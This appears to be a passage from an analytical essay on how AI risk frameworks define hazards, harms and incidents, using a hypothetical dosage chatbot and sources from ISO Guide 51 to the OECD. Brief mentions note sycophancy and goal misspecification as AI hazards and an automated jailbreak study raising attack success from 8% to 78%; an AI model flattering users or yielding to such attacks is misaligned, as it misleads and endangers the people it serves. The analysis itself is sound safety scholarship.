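The labels can mislead as well. Khlaaf's "occasional" begins at 1 in 1,000, which the guidance to ISO 14971 already calls "frequent".

MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, also looks for hazards in a model's output. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents the first full version of its safety benchmark, which sorts unacceptable responses into 12 "hazard categories". Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are contextual, because whether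 they are harmful depends on the application.

The names are mostly those of crimes and harms, but the hazard is the chatbot's response. For example, a chatbot may describe a violent crime as long as it doesn't enable, encourage or endorse one. Ghosh and colleagues define a hazard much as Guide 51 does, but they credit the definition to the OECD, whose own term "AI hazard" means an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Their wording isn't entirely consistent either, since an overview near the start of their paper explains physical hazards as "threats" and the other two groups as "risks".

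They say, however, that they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. The way the benchmark works explains why. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category, and the score is the percentage of responses that break the rules. Suppose one chatbot gives 60 responses that break the rules, all about weapons, and another gives 60 that are all defamatory. Both score 60 / 12,000 = 0.5%. Their grades for each category would differ, but the overall score does not account for severity. It also does not reflect how often people ask such questions, because contractors wrote the prompts to provoke bad responses and supplied the same number for every category.

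Most of the grades are also relative. MLCommons compares each system with a reference based on the two best-scoring small open models. A chatbot with 0.5% unacceptable responses earns "Very Good" if the reference rate is 1%. If better open models bring the reference rate down to 0.25%, the same chatbot drops to "Fair", even though it is no more dangerous to its users than before.

The benchmark would be particularly misleading for the dosage chatbot. In the category for specialised advice, labellers check whether the advice carries a disclaimer, not whether it is true. They pass a tenfold overdose followed by "please ask your pharmacist" and fail a correct dose that has no disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't test for inaccurate medical advice.

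A model's score also depends on how skilled the simulated users are. The benchmark's prompts imitate users who ask directly or try simple tricks, and leave out experts who adapt their attack to the model. In a preliminary study that MLCommons supported, the company PRISM Eval optimised its prompts automatically and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The benchmark therefore measures how often a hazard appears in response to simple prompts, which helps a developer compare two versions of a model. It is not enough to answer "Should I release this system?", one of the questions that Ghosh and colleagues hope the overall grade will help nontechnical readers answer.

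### A capability

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, classify what a model can do. Their safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, and set a threshold for each. Mylius describes these thresholds as tripwires in an "if-then" commitment, in which the company promises to take certain protective measures if a model reaches the threshold. To identify dangers, the frameworks available in 2025 relied on expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, and Mylius found no systematic method in them.

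A capability is a hazard under Guide 51 because it is present even if nobody uses it, just as hot coffee is a hazard in an empty kitchen. But it is awkward to remove, because a chatbot that can identify lethal doses can also warn a pharmacist about them. STPA would turn this hazard into the constraint "the chatbot must not be able to identify lethal doses", which would make the chatbot worse at its job.

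*Clear, Compelling Arguments* compares the developers' approach with safety engineering. Safety engineers start from a system in its context and ask what could cause harm there, from the first design until the system is switched off. Research on safety cases for frontier AI starts from capabilities, mostly concentrates on catastrophes, and often considers a model only when it is ready for release. This can leave out smaller harms that have the same origin as the catastrophes. The paper's example is sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, which could amplify bias or cause psychological harm.

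The paper then considers whether goal misspecification, where a system pursues a goal that differs from what people wanted, is a hazard only when the possible damage is large enough. Some researchers limit their safety cases to damage of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. Under Guide 51's definitions, a misspecified goal is a hazard whatever the size of the possible damage, because size is part of severity. A developer may still set priorities by examining only the most severe outcomes, but this doesn't change what counts as a hazard.

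The paper itself blurs a different distinction, the one between a capability and an event. It quotes Guide 51's definition of a hazardous event, then gives "CBRN capabilities" (the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) as an example. The hazardous event would be the model giving a usable recipe to somebody who wants one.

It also suggests that the developers' capability levels resemble the safety integrity levels used in industrial safety. The resemblance is limited because engineers set a safety integrity level by first assessing the risk of a hazard, then working out how reliably a safety function must perform. A capability level depends on what the model can do and requires no prior estimate of risk.

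These invented numbers show how far the two can diverge. Each year 200 people ask an AI model for help breaking into a hospital's computers. Without help, each has a 1% chance of succeeding. Model A raises this chance to 10%, which puts it above the developer's threshold. Model B raises it to only 2%, which leaves it below. Because A is above the threshold, the developer has given it strong safeguards, which refuse 99% of these requests, while B refuses half.

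| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per year | 200 | 200 |
| Share that gets past the safeguards | 1% | 50% |
| Added chance of success with the model's help | 9 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Expected extra break-ins per year | 0.18 | 1 |

The less capable model causes more than five times as many break-ins. If somebody published Model A so that anyone could run it without safeguards, the number of break-ins it causes would rise to 200 × 0.09 = 18 a year, although its capability would be unchanged. The threshold covers only the third row. It doesn't include how many people try, how well the safeguards work or how prepared the hospital is. A hospital with good backups, for example, would suffer less from each break-in.

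There are good reasons to have capability thresholds, but they don't justify calling Model B low-risk just because it is below one. A developer could argue that a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards, not to estimate risk, and in the example those safeguards made Model A safer than Model B. Capabilities are also easier to test than the intentions of 200 strangers. IEC's advice to judge most faults in medical software by severity alone rests on a similar doubt about probabilities.

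### A use by a malicious person

The break-ins require someone who wants to break in, and some authors include that person's conduct on the list. *The AI risk repository*, a review of published AI risk taxonomies, started from a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. That taxonomy has six areas, including "malicious uses", "information hazards" and "misinformation harms". A forged medical leaflet could belong under both "malicious uses" and "misinformation harms", because the first describes who acted and the second describes the result.

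Misuse also shows that a hazard need not involve a mistake. If somebody asks the dosage chatbot how to poison a relative, a correct answer is dangerous, so a list of the chatbot's errors would not include it, even if the accuracy tests were thorough.

Security engineers call the attempt to get a lethal dose out of the chatbot a threat. They call a weakness that lets the attempt succeed, such as a filter that accepts any question presented as homework, a vulnerability. Khlaaf says that a threat can lead to a hazard or count as a type of hazard, while Mylius treats "vulnerability" as the security equivalent of "hazard". A list of hazards that followed both would include the same poisoning twice, once for the attempt and once for the filter. Flood researchers also use "vulnerable" differently from security engineers, applying it to the relative rather than the chatbot.

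Khlaaf writes that safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security engineers protect the system from outside threats, often attackers. She therefore objects to proposals to rank AI harms with scoring schemes from security, because these schemes rate the severity and likelihood of vulnerabilities. A serious vulnerability in the filter might get a high score even if no poisoner ever found it, and a chatbot with no vulnerabilities could still give honest patients the wrong dose. She recommends making security analysis part of a wider safety assessment, where it can be used to identify ways an attacker might cause harm.

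Naming the misuse as the hazard, rather than the capability, draws attention to safeguards outside the model. For example, the hospital could require staff to log in, or limit how many questions one person may ask about lethal doses. The disadvantage is that misuses vary as much as people's motives, so the list never ends.

### A flaw in data or design

Outdated drug data, the last entry in the chatbot's table, is a fault that arises well before any patient is involved. In *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, Steimers and Schneider (2022) classify such faults and difficulties in a taxonomy for workplace safety. One block covers ethical aspects, namely fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The other covers whatever can make a system unreliable, including the complexity of its task and surroundings, poor explainability, weak security, hardware trouble and immature technology.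 When they checked a draft against the causes of several fatal accidents, they found that it omitted hardware.

"Source of risk" is the right name for most of these. Poor explainability doesn't injure a worker directly, but it makes it harder to notice that a robot arm's software is about to go wrong, and the arm can crush the worker's hand. Steimers and Schneider use Guide 51's definition of risk, so an assessor who has found a source still has to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They misuse the word "hazards" once, in the passage on fairness, where they list groups such as people of a certain nationality, religion or age and then refer to "these hazards", although these are the people whom unfair decisions might harm.

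Looking this far back can lead to very simple safeguards. Steimers and Schneider describe a robot arm that must never grab a person. Recognising people is hard for a machine because they vary so much in shape, posture and clothing. If the designers instead allow the arm to grip only certain workpieces, the software has to recognise only a few objects, which they can specify completely. An assessor who listed only "robot grabs worker" might have missed this option and tried to improve the detection of people, for example with a better camera.

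In some machines, the AI is the safeguard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report on such cases, lists "risk factors" much like those of Steimers and Schneider. For example, a metal press might have a camera that stops it whenever a hand comes near. The press is the hazard. If the camera's software wasn't trained on images of gloved hands, this flaw raises the probability of an injury, but the camera doesn't injure anyone. The Johner Institute makes the same distinction about a faulty final inspection in a factory, which it regards more as a failed protective measure than as a hazard.

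How much a flaw matters thus depends on what the software does in the system. ISO/IEC therefore sort uses of AI into levels. At the top level, the AI, like the camera, can make decisions within the safety system. At the bottom level, engineers have isolated it so well that it can't affect the safety system. If the AI fails to recognize gloved hands, a worker could lose a hand at the top level, but at the bottom level the press would still shut down in time. A list that contains only "unrepresentative training data" doesn't distinguish these two cases.

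Analysts must also decide how finely to divide the hazards. The Johner Institute warns that when several people work on one file without coordination, the same hazard can appear as "lack of biocompatibility", "toxic materials", "neurotoxic substances" and "botulinum toxin". It advises splitting a hazard only if the parts cause different harms or need different measures, and tracing the causes where a manufacturer can interrupt them. For the chatbot, this suggests recording one hazard, the dangerously wrong dose, and listing outdated drug data and misread decimal points as separate causes, since a weekly update would fix only the outdated data.

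## What counts as harm, and can a harm also be a hazard or a risk?

Wherever an analyst places the chatbot's hazard, the pathway from it should end in a harm. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage, which makes a harm look easier to recognise than a hazard, because an injury such as a broken arm is hard to dispute. But people may disagree about whether any damage has occurred when someone uses an AI system to mislead voters, read strangers' messages or turn down job applicants unfairly.

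### Harm that occurred and harm that might

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) offers a framework for such cases. Hoffmann and Frase developed it at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), partly by annotating about 100 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused damage.

CSET first divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so an outsider can observe and verify it afterwards, as with an injury, a dented car or lost income. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly, even if its cause can. For example, when a child watches a violent video on YouTube, an onlooker can see the video and perhaps some tears, but the child may be just as upset without crying. CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often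 about intangible harms. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment for the fans, and others would call it emotional distress and therefore harm.

Hoffmann and Frase's division between tangible and intangible harm doesn't match Guide 51's definition of harm. They class lost income as tangible, but it is not an injury and not obviously damage to property. They class psychological harm as intangible, but diagnosable depression damages a person's health, which Guide 51 counts as harm.

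The framework also separates a "harm event", where harm definitely occurred, from a "harm issue", where harm did not occur but reasonably could have. Near misses are harm issues in which harm was imminent. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate this with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle.

| What happens at the red light | CSET term | Nearest Guide 51 term |
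|---|---|---|
| the car injures a pedestrian | harm event | harm |
| the pedestrian jumps aside just in time | near miss | hazardous event without harm |
| the crossing is empty | harm issue | hazard |

All three rows count as "AI harm", because Hoffmann and Frase define an AI harm as a harm event or a harm issue with a direct link to an AI system's behaviour. An AI harm can therefore occur without any harm. It doesn't even need a dated event, since they also count the tendency of self-driving cars to lose track of the road in snow. By this definition the dosage chatbot could cause 100 AI harms a year. Two are injuries, 18 are near misses, and 80 are wrong answers that somebody corrected. (The 80 are not near misses, because CSET reserves that term for escapes through luck or an unusual intervention, and checking doses is a nurse's normal work.)

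The wide definition causes few problems in a database that keeps events and issues in separate columns. But in the version that CSET applied to the AI Incident Database, annotators separate events from issues only for tangible harm. The distinction is less clear for intangible harm, and news reports often lack the detail needed to make it. An entry about discrimination may therefore describe an injustice that somebody suffered or one that somebody might suffer. This uncertainty affects the harms that people already disagree about most.

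Harm can also occur without being recorded as an incident. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) mentions pupils who rely too much on AI, and companion chatbots that weaken people's relationships. Such damage builds up gradually and rarely appears as a single incident.

### An infringed right without a further loss

CSET's suggested categories of intangible harm include violations of privacy and of human or civil rights. In the earlier example, employees secretly read patients' conversations with the chatbot. If nobody finds out and the reading has no further consequences, the patients have suffered harm under the draft European standard's definition, but not under Guide 51's.

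Joel Feinberg's account of harm, which Placani (2017) adopts in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, offers a philosophical argument for answering yes. Feinberg understood harm as a setback to a person's interests, the things in which she has a stake. If somebody breaks a promise to her and by luck she ends up better off, she has still lost something, because the promise-breaker overrode her interest in settling part of her own future. Feinberg concluded that few wrongs are entirely harmless. Patients similarly have an interest in deciding who reads about their illnesses.

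If nearly every wrong is a harm, though, "harm" adds little to "wrong", and there are reasons to keep both words. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, points out that a person who injures an attacker in justified self-defence harms the attacker without wronging him. It may also be possible to wrong someone without harming him. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, without his noticing. On several plausible accounts she wrongs him, but that doesn't settle whether she also harms him.

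For a risk register, the fact that the employees have already read the conversations matters more. The interference is therefore an outcome, unlike a near miss, where the bad outcome didn't happen. A register that covers rights can list the interference as a harm. One that follows Guide 51 needs another heading for it, but shouldn't list it as a hazard merely because nobody fell ill.

### Worse off than what?

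Many philosophers define harm by a comparison. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula so that an AI system can take harm into account when it chooses an action. They compare the actual outcome y with the outcome y* that would have followed from some default action, such as giving a placebo:

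harm = sum over y* of P(y* | what happened) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The maximum excludes cases where the default would have been no better, and a mirror-image formula counts as benefit the cases where the default would have been worse.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If a treatment's effect doesn't depend on whether the patient would have recovered anyway, the results for 100 patients are as follows.

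| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Die | 20 | 20 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated (harm) | 0 | 10 |

Benefit minus harm is 30 for both treatments, because 30 more patients survive than the 50 who would without treatment. Both treatments also lead to the same number of deaths, but Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically prefer the first. To reproduce that preference, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ represents how much an agent dislikes causing harm. With survival worth 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is above zero.

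The example is a problem for the idea that harm is simply damage that has occurred. Both hospitals have 20 dead patients, but they differ in what would have happened to those patients otherwise. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so an estimate needs a causal model as well as data. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) is about software that gives an expert a set of possible answers to choose from. The software does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with its help. Under certain assumptions, observational data are enough to estimate or bound how often this happens.

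*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes cases in which the simple comparison gives strange results. In one, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so by the simple comparison it didn't harm him. The same problem arises if a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before rebels would have killed everyone there. CSET's framework counts damage as an AI harm only if it would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. Read literally, it would not count the deaths in the bombing as an AI harm.

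Beckers and colleagues solve this by holding some facts fixed while changing others. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes only the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion by following particular causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose the paths.

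In another case, Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with them, but it seems wrong to call this harm. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a default level of wellbeing, which depends on what a person can reasonably expect. An event harms somebody if it leaves her below that level and causes this outcome rather than a better one. Robin had no claim to the clubs, so he suffers no harm. An American waiter who gets no tip is harmed because tips are a normal part of his income, but a waiter in a European country where nobody expects a tip is not.

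The hardest case for AI is a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its designers assume that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to react, so the software doesn't alert him and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. Steering into the fence caused his injury, and 0.5 is below the default of 1, so the car harmed him. But it did not *strictly* harm him, because his utility would have been 0 if it had done nothing. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle and been unhurt. If the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him.

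The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which alternatives to include. It doesn't settle which of them is right, and Beckers and colleagues don't intend it to. In a similar dispute, the disagreement is about the default. A hospital uses software that is more accurate than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and she dies. Her family compares her death with what a doctor would probably have found, while the hospital compares it only with the outcomes possible under its policy of using the software.

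An analyst who can choose the default could also choose the verdict, but Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. They object instead to Richens and colleagues' default *action*. In their example, a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction to the medicine. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor did exactly that. This is a fair criticism of that default. If the default were no treatment, however, the formula would count the reaction as harm, so both approaches depend on a well-chosen comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) still treats the causal and counterfactual accounts as two rival groups.

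Much of this trouble disappears if a register records separately whether the person suffered damage and whether the AI caused it. Bob and the patient with the tumour both suffered damage. Deciding whether the AI caused it requires a comparison, and the entry should state which one. Guide 51's definition of harm covers only whether there was damage, so it can stay simple.

### Is exposure to a risk already a harm?

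Of the 20 patients who receive an unchecked wrong dose from the chatbot each year, 18 are not injured. Whether those 18 have still suffered harm could matter in court. Adar and Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm* that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries. If exposure is a harm, the 18 may also meet this requirement.

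Bowen tests the idea with a case that removes every later consequence. Shooter creeps into the bedroom of her housemate, Target, and plays Russian roulette on her while she sleeps. No bullet fires, and Shooter never does it again. If Target later learned of it and lost sleep, that would be an ordinary harm. The dispute is whether Shooter had already harmed Target by pulling the trigger.

In her 2003 article "Is Risk a Harm?", Claire Finkelstein argued that risk is a harm. As Bowen presents her argument, people want not to be at risk, and frustrating people's desires can make their lives go worse. Shooter frustrates Target's desire to be safe from bullets, so Target is worse off even though she sleeps through it.

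Bowen replies that this desire is derivative. Target wants to avoid the risk only because she wants to avoid the bullet. Satisfying a derivative desire doesn't seem to improve a life by itself. If a man wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski, and it snows but he doesn't go, the snow has done him no good. By the same reasoning, a risk that doesn't materialise hasn't made Target's life worse. Some people might dislike risk for its own sake, but then Shooter would harm them and not people who lack that dislike, even though what she does seems just as serious in either case.

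Other accounts explain the harm of imposing a risk differently. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap, which removes the option of stepping there safely and so reduces a person's autonomy even if she never steps there. This fits a patient who has to choose between treatments, but it is hard to say what option a sleeping woman loses, and a baby has no autonomy to reduce. Placani appeals to dignity instead. Someone who aims a gun at another person treats her as a target and denies her equal standing, whether or not the bullet hits. Bowen thinks this reverses the order of explanation, because imposing the risk is disrespectful only if people already have a duty not to impose it. Placani limits her main argument to risks that people impose intentionally, without consent and in pursuit of harm, which excludes the chatbot's errors. She allows that negligence can also offend against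 dignity, but she doesn't work out when.

Bowen's last objection applies to every version of the view that exposure to risk is itself a harm. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm, one person has a 50% chance of a shock and another has a 25% chance, and both get the shock. If exposure is a harm in proportion to the probability, the first person has suffered 100 + 50 = 150 and the second 100 + 25 = 125. Yet they seem to have suffered equally. Finkelstein answers that the outcome absorbs the harm of exposure once the danger materialises, so both totals are 100. But then the same shock makes the first person worse off by 100 − 50 = 50 and the second by 100 − 25 = 75. Bowen also sees no good reason why exposure should remain a harm for people who escape the outcome but not for those who suffer it.

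I think Bowen has the stronger argument about accidents, where nobody aims at anyone. He accepts that Shooter does something seriously wrong, but denies that it is wrong because she harms Target. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that imposing a risk, measured as a frequency, should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if those require harm. A legislature that agreed with Bowen could still forbid exposing people to the risk because doing so is wrong.

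These philosophers use "risk" to mean something closer to Guide 51's "hazardous situation" than to its "risk". They ask whether a sleeping woman is harmed when a gun is pointed at her, and a number that an assessor assigns to this situation can't harm her. On either view, there is a reason to record exposure separately from injury. On Bowen's view, the 18 uninjured patients were in a hazardous situation but suffered no harm. On Finkelstein's view, they suffered a harm of exposure, which is different from an injury.

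Suppose a hospital counts an injury from a wrong dose as 100 units of harm, and each of 20 exposed patients has a 10% chance of injury. The expected harm is 20 × 0.1 × 100 = 200 units. If the hospital also counts each exposure to the risk as 10 units of harm, the exposures add 20 × 10 = 200, and the total doubles to 400 although no patient is in any more danger. With Finkelstein's absorption, the total is 380, because the two patients expected to be injured no longer count for their exposure.

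Heidi Hurd had objected that it is circular to call the risk of a harm a harm. Placani answers that there are two harms, one in exposing somebody to risk and one in the outcome that may follow, and that the risk concerns only the outcome. Anyone who accepts her view can therefore add a column for exposure but must leave it out when calculating risk.

### A harm on one pathway, a hazard on the next

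A different overlap arises when one harm leads to another. Hoffmann and Frase note that psychological harm can lead to medical bills, and intellectual property theft can lead to damages in court. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) warns that primary, secondary and tertiary impacts are harder to tell apart than they look. If the chatbot company left its patients' records on a server without a password, two analysts might describe the consequences like this.

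| Role | Pathway to a loss of privacy | Pathway to fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | a server without a password | copied medical records |
| Hazardous situation | strangers can reach a patient's record | a criminal has her name, address and date of birth |
| Hazardous event | somebody copies the record | the criminal takes out a loan in her name |
| Harm | she no longer controls who knows about her illness | she owes €3,000 |

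The leaked record is part of the harm in the first pathway and the hazard in the second, and both analysts are correct. The first ends the pathway with the patient's loss of privacy. The second starts from the leak because a bank can still do something about the fraud. If the bank cancels the debt, the patient gets her money back and the bank bears the loss, so the analyst also has to specify who is harmed at the end of the pathway.

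A false belief can likewise be a harm or a hazard. Suppose a chatbot tells 10,000 people that an election is on Wednesday, when it is on Tuesday. A researcher studying chatbots' effects on readers may count each false belief as a harm, as CSET's category of detrimental content allows. For an election official, the beliefs are a hazard, and the harm is the votes that people fail to cast. Under Guide 51, neither the belief nor the lost vote is a harm, so the classification depends on the definition of harm as well as the endpoint.

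Whether an item counts as a hazard, a risk or a harm depends on its role in a named pathway. An entry has to state who suffers the harm, which definition of harm applies, and where the analysis starts and stops.

"Harm" and "hazard" are both useful terms even though a leak can be either, depending on who is looking. Similarly, a payment is income for a shop and an expense for its customer, and accountants need both terms. Some things can fill only one of the two roles. Hot coffee in an untouched cup isn't a harm on any pathway, because nobody has lost anything, and an injury that could lead to nothing further isn't a hazard. Whether an event happened doesn't depend on the viewpoint, so if somebody copied the records on 3 March, that is a dated event in both pathways. Risk belongs to a pathway as a whole, so the loss of privacy and the fraud each have their own probability and severity.

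The rule does have a price. A bare entry such as "data leak" has no unit until somebody supplies the pathway, and two careful readers may supply different ones. For lists that state their pathways, the rule makes the distinction precise. For the others, "Is this a hazard or a harm?" may have no correct answer. (Counting both the leak and the fraud in one total is a separate problem.)

### Hazards with the names of harms

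The official vocabulary can confuse even an analyst who understands the pathway from hazard to harm, because it accepts names like "drowning hazard" that give the harm and leave out its source. An AI equivalent is "discrimination hazard", which doesn't show whether the source is the training data, the model or the way an employer uses its scores. A reader who notices only the word "discrimination" might classify it as a harm.

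It is safer for a label to name both the hazard and the harm, as in "deep water (drowning)" or "outdated drug data (overdose)". This also keeps two hazards separate when they can lead to the same harm. A pool and a bath are both drowning hazards, but a fence helps only with the pool.

French adds a second difficulty because *risque* can mean either "risk" or "hazard". IEC explains that *risque* followed by a qualifier is a synonym for "hazard", so *risque de noyade* is a drowning hazard. But a French speaker can also say that the *risque de noyade* is low and mean the risk. A translator who finds the phrase in a register has to check whether the author assessed how likely and how serious a drowning would be, or only identified a hazard, such as a pool.

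## When does an event count as an AI incident?

Guide 51 does not define "incident", so database operators, international organisations and legislatures have written their own definitions. These definitions differ most on whether harm must have occurred. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, treats this as a separate design choice, the "level of risk materialization". Depending on this choice alone, the dosage chatbot has 2, 20 or 100 incidents a year.

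### The definitions compared

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions that AI databases and laws use. Some, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, require actual harm. Broader definitions also count events that could have caused harm. The AI Incident Database uses one, as does AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires harm with one exception, and New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition.

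Aviation and workplace safety had definitions of an incident long before AI did. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, defines the term in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international flight. ISO 45001, ISO's standard on health and safety at work, also defines it.

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, "incident" | no, near harm is enough | somebody alleges the harm or near harm, and an AI system is implicated |
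| AI Incident Database, "issue" | no, it has yet to occur or nobody has detected it | somebody alleges that an AI system could cause it |
| AIAAIC, "incident" | no, potential harm is enough | the event is sudden, becomes public and amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
| OECD, "AI incident" | yes | an AI system led to the harm, directly or indirectly |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | yes, but breaching a duty that protects fundamental rights is enough | other harm must be serious |
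| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | yes, in three of four categories | a frontier model is involved |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, "critical safety incident" | the same as in California | the same as in California |
| ICAO, "incident" | no, and serious harm makes it an "accident" instead | it affects or could affect the safe operation of an aircraft |
| ISO 45001, "incident" | no | it arises from work and could cause, or does cause, injury or ill health |

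The word "alleged" in the AI Incident Database's definition matters as much as "harm". If a family blames the chatbot for a death and the hospital blames a mislabelled bottle, the editors can record the event without deciding who is right. The database has a separate category, "issue", for harms that have yet to occur or that nobody has detected. A warning that outdated drug data could cause overdoses is an issue, and an overdose that a patient only just avoids is an incident. (CSET's similar term "harm issue" includes the near misses as well.)

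Under AIAAIC's definition, an overdose that only the ward knows about is not an incident, but it becomes one when a newspaper reports it. This is practical for a public repository, which can't list events that haven't been made public. It is less suitable for a hospital's own records, because most of the events in them never reach the newspapers. The definition also requires the event to be sudden, which excludes damage that builds up slowly, such as pupils' growing dependence on AI.

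Aviation and the AI Act use "incident" in nearly opposite ways. ICAO calls an event in which a flight kills or seriously injures somebody an accident, and it defines incidents as occurrences other than accidents. Under the AI Act, a death is one of the outcomes that make an incident serious enough to report. Somebody who moved from an airline to an AI company could therefore misread "no incidents this year", because under ICAO's definition the phrase doesn't rule out a fatal crash.

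ISO 45001 counts near misses as incidents. If a hammer falls from a scaffold, the fall is an incident whether the hammer breaks a worker's foot or lands next to her. The standard covers only injury and ill health, so the fall would not be an incident if the hammer could only have dented a parked car.

### Where does a near miss begin?

Even the definitions that include near misses are vague about what counts as one. Among the chatbot's patients, the one who tolerated an overdose had a near miss on any reasonable reading. The one who forgot to take the medicine probably had one too, but never came as close to harm.

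It is debatable whether a wrong answer that a nurse corrects in time is an incident. CSET does not count it, but a hospital that wants to know how often the chatbot makes dangerous mistakes would. If a register included only cases like the overdose, the number of incidents it recorded would depend largely on luck. Adding every corrected answer would make it mostly a measure of how often the hazard arises.

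Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss among the field's open problems. They also describe a proposal for mandatory reporting that builds on the OECD's definition of an incident but, unlike the OECD, counts near misses. Mature high-risk industries record near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### The OECD's five terms

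*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's scheme, which draws on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. The scheme separates actual from potential harm, then grades each by severity.

The four kinds of harm that count are harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

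| Term | What it covers | Example for the dosage chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | an AI system leads to one of the four kinds of harm | a patient vomits after an overdose |
| serious AI incident | the harm is a death or is otherwise serious | a patient dies |
| AI disaster | a serious incident disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope | overdoses fill every intensive care bed on an island |
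| AI hazard | something could plausibly lead to an AI incident | a patient takes twice her dose and tolerates it |
| serious AI hazard | something could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | the same happens with a chemotherapy drug |

The categories overlap by design, so every disaster is also a serious incident, and every serious incident is also an incident. The criterion of capacity to cope comes from definitions of disaster by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the Red Cross. Under this criterion, whether an event is a disaster depends on where it happens as well as the damage it does. A large city's hospitals might be able to handle the overdoses that overwhelm the island.

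Perset and Aranda leave the threshold for "serious" to each jurisdiction. They also allow small incidents to add up to a serious one, which is why the definitions include the phrase "series of events". For example, mild nausea in a hundred patients could count as a serious incident, depending on the jurisdiction.

The OECD counts psychological harm as harm to health. It places misinformation and damage to a person's reputation under rights, and financial losses and damage to an *organisation's* reputation under property. "Reputational damage to the provider" is therefore a harm for the OECD, though not under Guide 51. If the chatbot's mistakes caused its maker to lose a hospital contract, that loss could be an AI incident even if no patient was injured. An incident can also occur before anyone uses the system, because training a model on copyrighted text may infringe somebody's rights.

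### Three meanings of "AI hazard"

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Perset and Aranda clarify that the term includes near misses, as well as "AI-related risks" insofar as they could lead to incidents. Elements of a system's design, training and operating context can also be hazards.

At least three entries about the chatbot would therefore have the same label. A patient's lucky escape on 3 March is an event. Drug data that are two years out of date are a source of harm, which Guide 51 calls a hazard, and they may stay on a server for years. A one in 50,000 chance of injury per answer, together with the severity of the injury, is a risk. This risk is an estimate that changes when somebody collects better figures.

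The OECD's earlier stocktaking paper, a survey of existing terminology, includes a figure on the differences between AI incidents, hazards and near misses. Its 2024 definitions instead treat near misses as one kind of hazard.

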